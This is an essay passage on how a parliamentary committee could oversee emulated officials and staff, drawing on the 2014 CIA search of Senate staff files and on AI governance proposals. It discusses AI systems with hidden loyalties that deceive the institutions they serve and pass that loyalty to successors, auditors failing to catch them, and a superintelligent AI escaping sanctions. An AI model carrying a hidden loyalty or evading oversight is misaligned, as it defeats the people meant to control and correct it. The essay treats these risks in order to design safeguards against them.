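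The staff also found drafts of an internal review in which, according to Feinstein, CIA officers acknowledged significant wrongdoing. By January 2014 some CIA personnel suspected that the staff had obtained these drafts improperly. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes how, between 9 and 12 January, two CIA lawyers had three technicians use their administrator rights to search the drive of the committee's majority staff. CIA director John Brennan ordered a halt on 14 January, but the agency's security office went on to examine some of the staff's emails. The CIA also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

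The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that the five employees had acted improperly, that the technicians had not been candid with investigators, and that the facts did not support the criminal report. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation.

A board that Brennan convened came to nearly the opposite view in the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). It pointed out that the two sides had never signed an agreement about access, and that the CIA owned the network and monitored all of it for security. At every login, the committee's staff had clicked past a warning that they had no expectation of privacy. The board found that the five had acted reasonably and recommended no discipline. It accepted that reading the committee's emails was inappropriate, though it counted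 only five emails and thought none of them important.

The inspector general and the board disagreed about whether the search was proper, but they agreed that the CIA ran the computers. The board admitted that the CIA never built the stand-alone system. The committee's files sat on the same network as the CIA's, separated only by access permissions. The committee was therefore relying on a promise that the CIA could break at any time.

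Feinstein argued convincingly that the CIA could not have removed documents if the committee had worked in the Senate, but working there would not have given the committee any document the CIA chose to withhold. In return for working on the CIA's premises, the committee got unredacted material that the two sides might otherwise have fought over in court. Other overseers are likely to be offered the same bargain, in which an office shows them everything as long as they look at it on the office's premises.

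Human staff could limit the damage. They remembered what had gone missing, and they took a printed part of the internal review to a safe in the Senate. An emulated analyst running on the director's computers could do neither. An administrator could restore her to a state saved before she read a document, and she would not know the document had existed. He could also search her memories, as the CIA's technicians searched the drive.

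### Computers, money and the off switch

The committee should therefore run its staff on machines that the officials do not control, which would be expensive. Ten emulated staff need about 200,000 chips at the memo's central estimate. If the staff work 2,000 hours a year, the chips will be idle more than three-quarters of the time, and someone will soon suggest sharing the government's data centre. Sharing one with the courts, the auditors and the opposition would be safer, because they have less reason to tamper with the committee's staff.

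The CIA's board recommended that when two branches of government share a network, both sign terms in advance on ownership, monitoring, incident reporting and accountability. Such terms would have settled much of the 2014 argument but would not have prevented the search, so they are a poor substitute for separate machines.

The committee must also be able to shut down its own staff, in case they are dishonest, without letting the director do the same. Suppose three people hold keys, and the director has an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each of them. If any one key can stop the staff, she has a 27 per cent chance of being able to silence them. If all three keys are needed, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but she has a 27 per cent chance of being able to block a justified shutdown. If any two keys are enough, each chance is about 3 per cent.

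Cutting off the money is an easier way to stop the staff. The director in the running example can move funds between departments, and unless the law forbids it, she could take the committee's. Human staff might work unpaid for a few weeks, but emulations stop as soon as nobody pays for their hardware. At the memo's prices, ten staff cost $800 million a year, so a reserve to keep them running for three months would be $200 million. Parliament could instead fix the staff's budget at a tenth of whatever the officials' office spends. The director could then cut the staff's budget only by cutting her own office's by ten times as much.

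### Suppliers with other loyalties

A supplier could corrupt the staff before the committee hires them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, describes the danger of hidden loyalties. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. The executive could then order the system to build the same loyalty into its successors. Auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker than the company's, or because the company gave them too little access to the model and its training data. Forethought acknowledged that the deception researchers had trained into AI systems by then was basic and easy to detect.

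Nobody understands brains well enough to edit a loyalty into an emulated one. A corrupt supplier would find it easier to scan someone who was already loyal to the director, and she would be as hard to catch with honesty tests as any other spy. But the supplier also writes the software that runs the emulation, and could leave itself a way to read or change her state later. Choosing staff from a different lineage would not remove that risk.

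Forethought recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. It adds that buying military robots from several makers gives little protection if they all build on one company's AI. The same would be true of emulated staff. Suppose three firms each supply one analyst, each firm has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, and the committee follows the majority. Corrupt analysts would then control the result about 0.7 per cent of the time. If all three firms use one company's emulation software, and that company has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt, the figure rises to about 2.7 per cent.

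Forethought also wants AI companies to share their strongest capabilities with several groups, including auditors and, for strategic advice, representatives of all political parties. This can conflict with the need for an independent supplier, because staff from the director's own supplier would match her office in skill but might be secretly loyal to her. Suppose that staff from the leading supplier recognise 80 per cent of violations and staff from a weaker rival 50 per cent, and that each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of secretly serving the director, in which case its staff would catch none. On average the leading supplier's staff would catch 72 per cent and the rival's 45 per cent, so a committee that could use only one would choose the leading supplier. With both it would catch about 85 per cent, and it would still catch 45 per cent if the leading supplier were corrupt.

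Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) opens with the dispute that followed when the US Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A committee that took all its staff from one firm could lose them if the government fell out with that firm.

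### Approval before deployment

O'Keefe, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, wants legislators to examine powerful AI systems before the executive branch can use them. The Senate confirms the heads of US departments but not most of their staff, because confirming them all would leave it time for little else. If one AI system could do nearly all of a department's work, he argues, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head.

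Congress would therefore ban AI by default in certain "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and prosecution. To use a system for one of these, the president would have to submit a technical description, the planned safeguards, a list of permitted users and the test results, and Congress would have to approve it by ordinary law. Narrow AI tools, testing and development would have standing permission. Officials who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

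The scheme would suit emulated officials quite well. O'Keefe compares judging an AI system's character to a confirmation hearing, and legislators have more practice judging people than judging AI systems. A parliament could question the director's emulation, approve a particular saved state, and set in law how many copies may run and how fast. It would also have to say which later changes need fresh approval, as O'Keefe suggests for software. That would be harder for an emulation, because she changes with daily experience.

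Under the US constitution, Congress could find it easier to refuse approval for a system than to withdraw it later. Repealing an approval would take the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. O'Keefe suggests that Congress could make approvals expire, or make them void if the executive breaks the conditions. Expiry looks essential for emulated officials, because anyone who wants to keep them would have to win a new vote.

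O'Keefe anticipates the objection that Congress is too divided and has too little expertise for this job. He proposes an office for AI research that Congress alone controls, with separate majority and minority staff and some shared experts. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. The office would have its own secure computers and would not depend on executive bodies for information. This is close to what the budget committee needs. But O'Keefe expects the staff to rely heavily on tests run by outsiders and the executive branch, and he doubts that more resources would be enough to get Congress to act.

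Congress has little of this now. It gets reports on AI from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and from its research service, but its Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding long ago. The executive branch has gone further. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the US government has reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in a raid in Venezuela and for targeting in Iran. A recent executive order gives parts of the government privileged access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If new models came out every 90 days and overseers received each one 30 days late, overseers would be a version behind a third of the time.

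Outside inspectors also rely on the companies they inspect for resources. When METR and Redwood researchers examined OpenAI's agents, for example, OpenAI supplied the computing power and the AI model as well as the records.

The policy ideas include complete logs of the government's use of AI, automatic alerts to oversight bodies about suspicious behaviour, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to audit national security systems. They also include training, custom tools and technical experts for legislators and judges. Of these, the logs would matter most to the budget committee, because its staff would examine them. The director's office could alter the logs if it kept the only copy, so each entry would have to go straight to a machine the committee owned.

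| What officials could control | Forethought, 2025 report | Forethought, policy ideas | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of person or model | Several suppliers, audits for hidden loyalties | Rules for buying AI, tests of honesty and lawfulness | Legislature approves each high-risk system |
| Computers | Security that senior insiders cannot bypass | No single company in control of a government project | Legislature has its own secure computers |
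| Budget | More technical capacity in the legislature | More capacity for auditors | Protected funding for the minority's staff |
| Records | Deep access for independent auditors | Full logs, automatic alerts | Reporting duties attached to each approval |
| Power to switch off | Fixed off switches for autonomous weapons | Expiry dates for a government AI project | Approvals that expire or become void |

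These proposals are all for AI systems, and most of them restrain the systems that officials use. A committee would have to apply the same measures to its own emulated staff. It would also need a guarantee that the officials cannot switch off the staff who examine them.

### Checks that fail together

Even if nobody tampers with the staff, the members may be approving decisions that they cannot explain. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. He sets six requirements for any governing body:

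- **Legitimacy:** it has a justified claim to govern.
- **Accountability:** it can be made to answer for what it does, and to face consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** people can effectively contest its decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** it decides only what lower levels of government cannot handle.
- **Resilience:** its failure does not bring down everything else.

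Rost applies these to existing institutions and then to an imagined superintelligent AI with limited powers. The AI has structural failures on four: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience.

Rost's argument about how checks fail applies most directly to the committee. Legislators who can't follow a central bank's reasoning can still question its governor and replace her, so a weakness in one check leaves the others working. Rost argues that the checks stop being independent when the governing body is far more capable than its overseers. Overseers who can't evaluate its work can't follow its reasons, judge its answers or know when to punish it, so all three checks fail together. He makes a similar argument about legitimacy, accountability and non-domination as a group, but thinks the other three requirements fail for separate reasons.

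Suppose the committee has three checks, each of which stops half of bad transfers. If the checks fail independently, together they stop 87.5 per cent. If all three depend entirely on advice from the same staff, they succeed and fail together, so they stop only 50 per cent, and a fourth check of the same kind would add nothing. If the committee also let the river towns object during the ten-day delay, and their objections on their own stopped 30 per cent of bad transfers, independently of the staff, the total would rise to 65 per cent.

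Whether Rost's claim applies to emulated officials depends on which of his tests one uses. He sees a structural threat to legitimacy only in reasoning that no human mind could follow, not in reasoning that people merely lack the tools to inspect. An emulated economist reasons as people do, so a biological expert with enough time could follow her. But Rost also calls a gap in ability radical once overseers can no longer evaluate officials well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, and the unaided budget committee has already reached that point. Its checks could therefore fail together, but it doesn't face the deeper problem of justifying decisions that nobody could understand.

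Rost's argument is conceptual, and the CIA dispute is a small test of it among people of similar ability. The committee lost control of its staff's drive, but the inspector general still investigated his own agency and Feinstein still took the matter to the Senate floor. As Rost would expect, one failure did not cause every other check to fail. However, the inspector general, the accountability board and the Justice Department all belonged to the executive branch, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Lack of expertise does not seem to have been the reason, and checks can also fail together because the people who run them have the same employer.

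Some checks need very little expertise. Rost regards sanctions as the most tractable part of accountability, and doubts them mainly because a superintelligent AI might escape them. An emulated director running on state-controlled hardware would find escape much harder. A fixed term would remove her even if the members could not judge her forecasts well enough to know whether she deserved dismissal. Rost considers only a single AI, and says that several systems checking one another might change parts of his analysis. Rival staffs would be one such arrangement, provided they did not share a supplier.

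### Answering for work that staff have done

Officials can rely on staff and still be accountable. Ministers already sign work they could not have done themselves, and in parliamentary systems a minister answers for her whole department, including papers she has never read. Rost's own account of central banks supports the comparison with ministers, because he says legislators can assess monetary policy with the help of staff economists.

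A more awkward example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The company kept its method secret, and the court required warnings about the program's limits. Judges could let the score inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. Rost thinks the distinction between informing and determining holds only while judges can form their own view. Unlike judges deciding a sentence, the members cannot form their own view of a river forecast. Even under a rule that their staff only advise, the staff would therefore hold most of the real authority.

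The members can still answer for the result, because voters can dismiss them for relying on bad advice. But for the decision to be really theirs, they also need their own reasons for it, which need not be the hydrologist's. A member might say that she would accept a 2 per cent risk of flooding for better hospitals but not 10 per cent, and that she believed the hydrologist whose forecasts had matched past winters. She could explain this without help from her staff, and voters could argue with it.

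This resembles a view of authority that Rost takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record. On this view, the members can defer to the hydrologist about the river, but not about how much flood risk is worth accepting for the hospitals.

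A member who can say only that the staff recommended a transfer has approved somebody else's decision. The committee could check for this by having each member write down, without help, what the transfer would sacrifice and what finding would have changed her vote. With fifty recommendations a week, she could do this properly for only a few. Delegating the rest openly would be more honest. The staff would clear smaller transfers under rules the members had set, sign the decisions themselves and answer to the committee for them. The members would answer for the rules and the choice of staff.

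Without such an arrangement, it can become unclear whether a superior or his experts are responsible for a decision, as happened at the CIA in January 2014. One of the lawyers said that Brennan had personally told them to find out whether the Senate's staff had opened or printed the internal review. The inspector general found no evidence that he had ordered the first enquiries or known of them at the time. The CIA's board blamed a misunderstanding, saying that Brennan had not realised what techniques it would take to answer his questions and that the lawyer had not realised Brennan expected nothing intrusive. The board had difficulty establishing exactly when things happened because some of the conversations took place by telephone or face to face.

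A committee with emulated staff could keep a better record by logging every instruction and storing a copy of the analyst who received it. The members would have to let investigators see what they had told the analyst.
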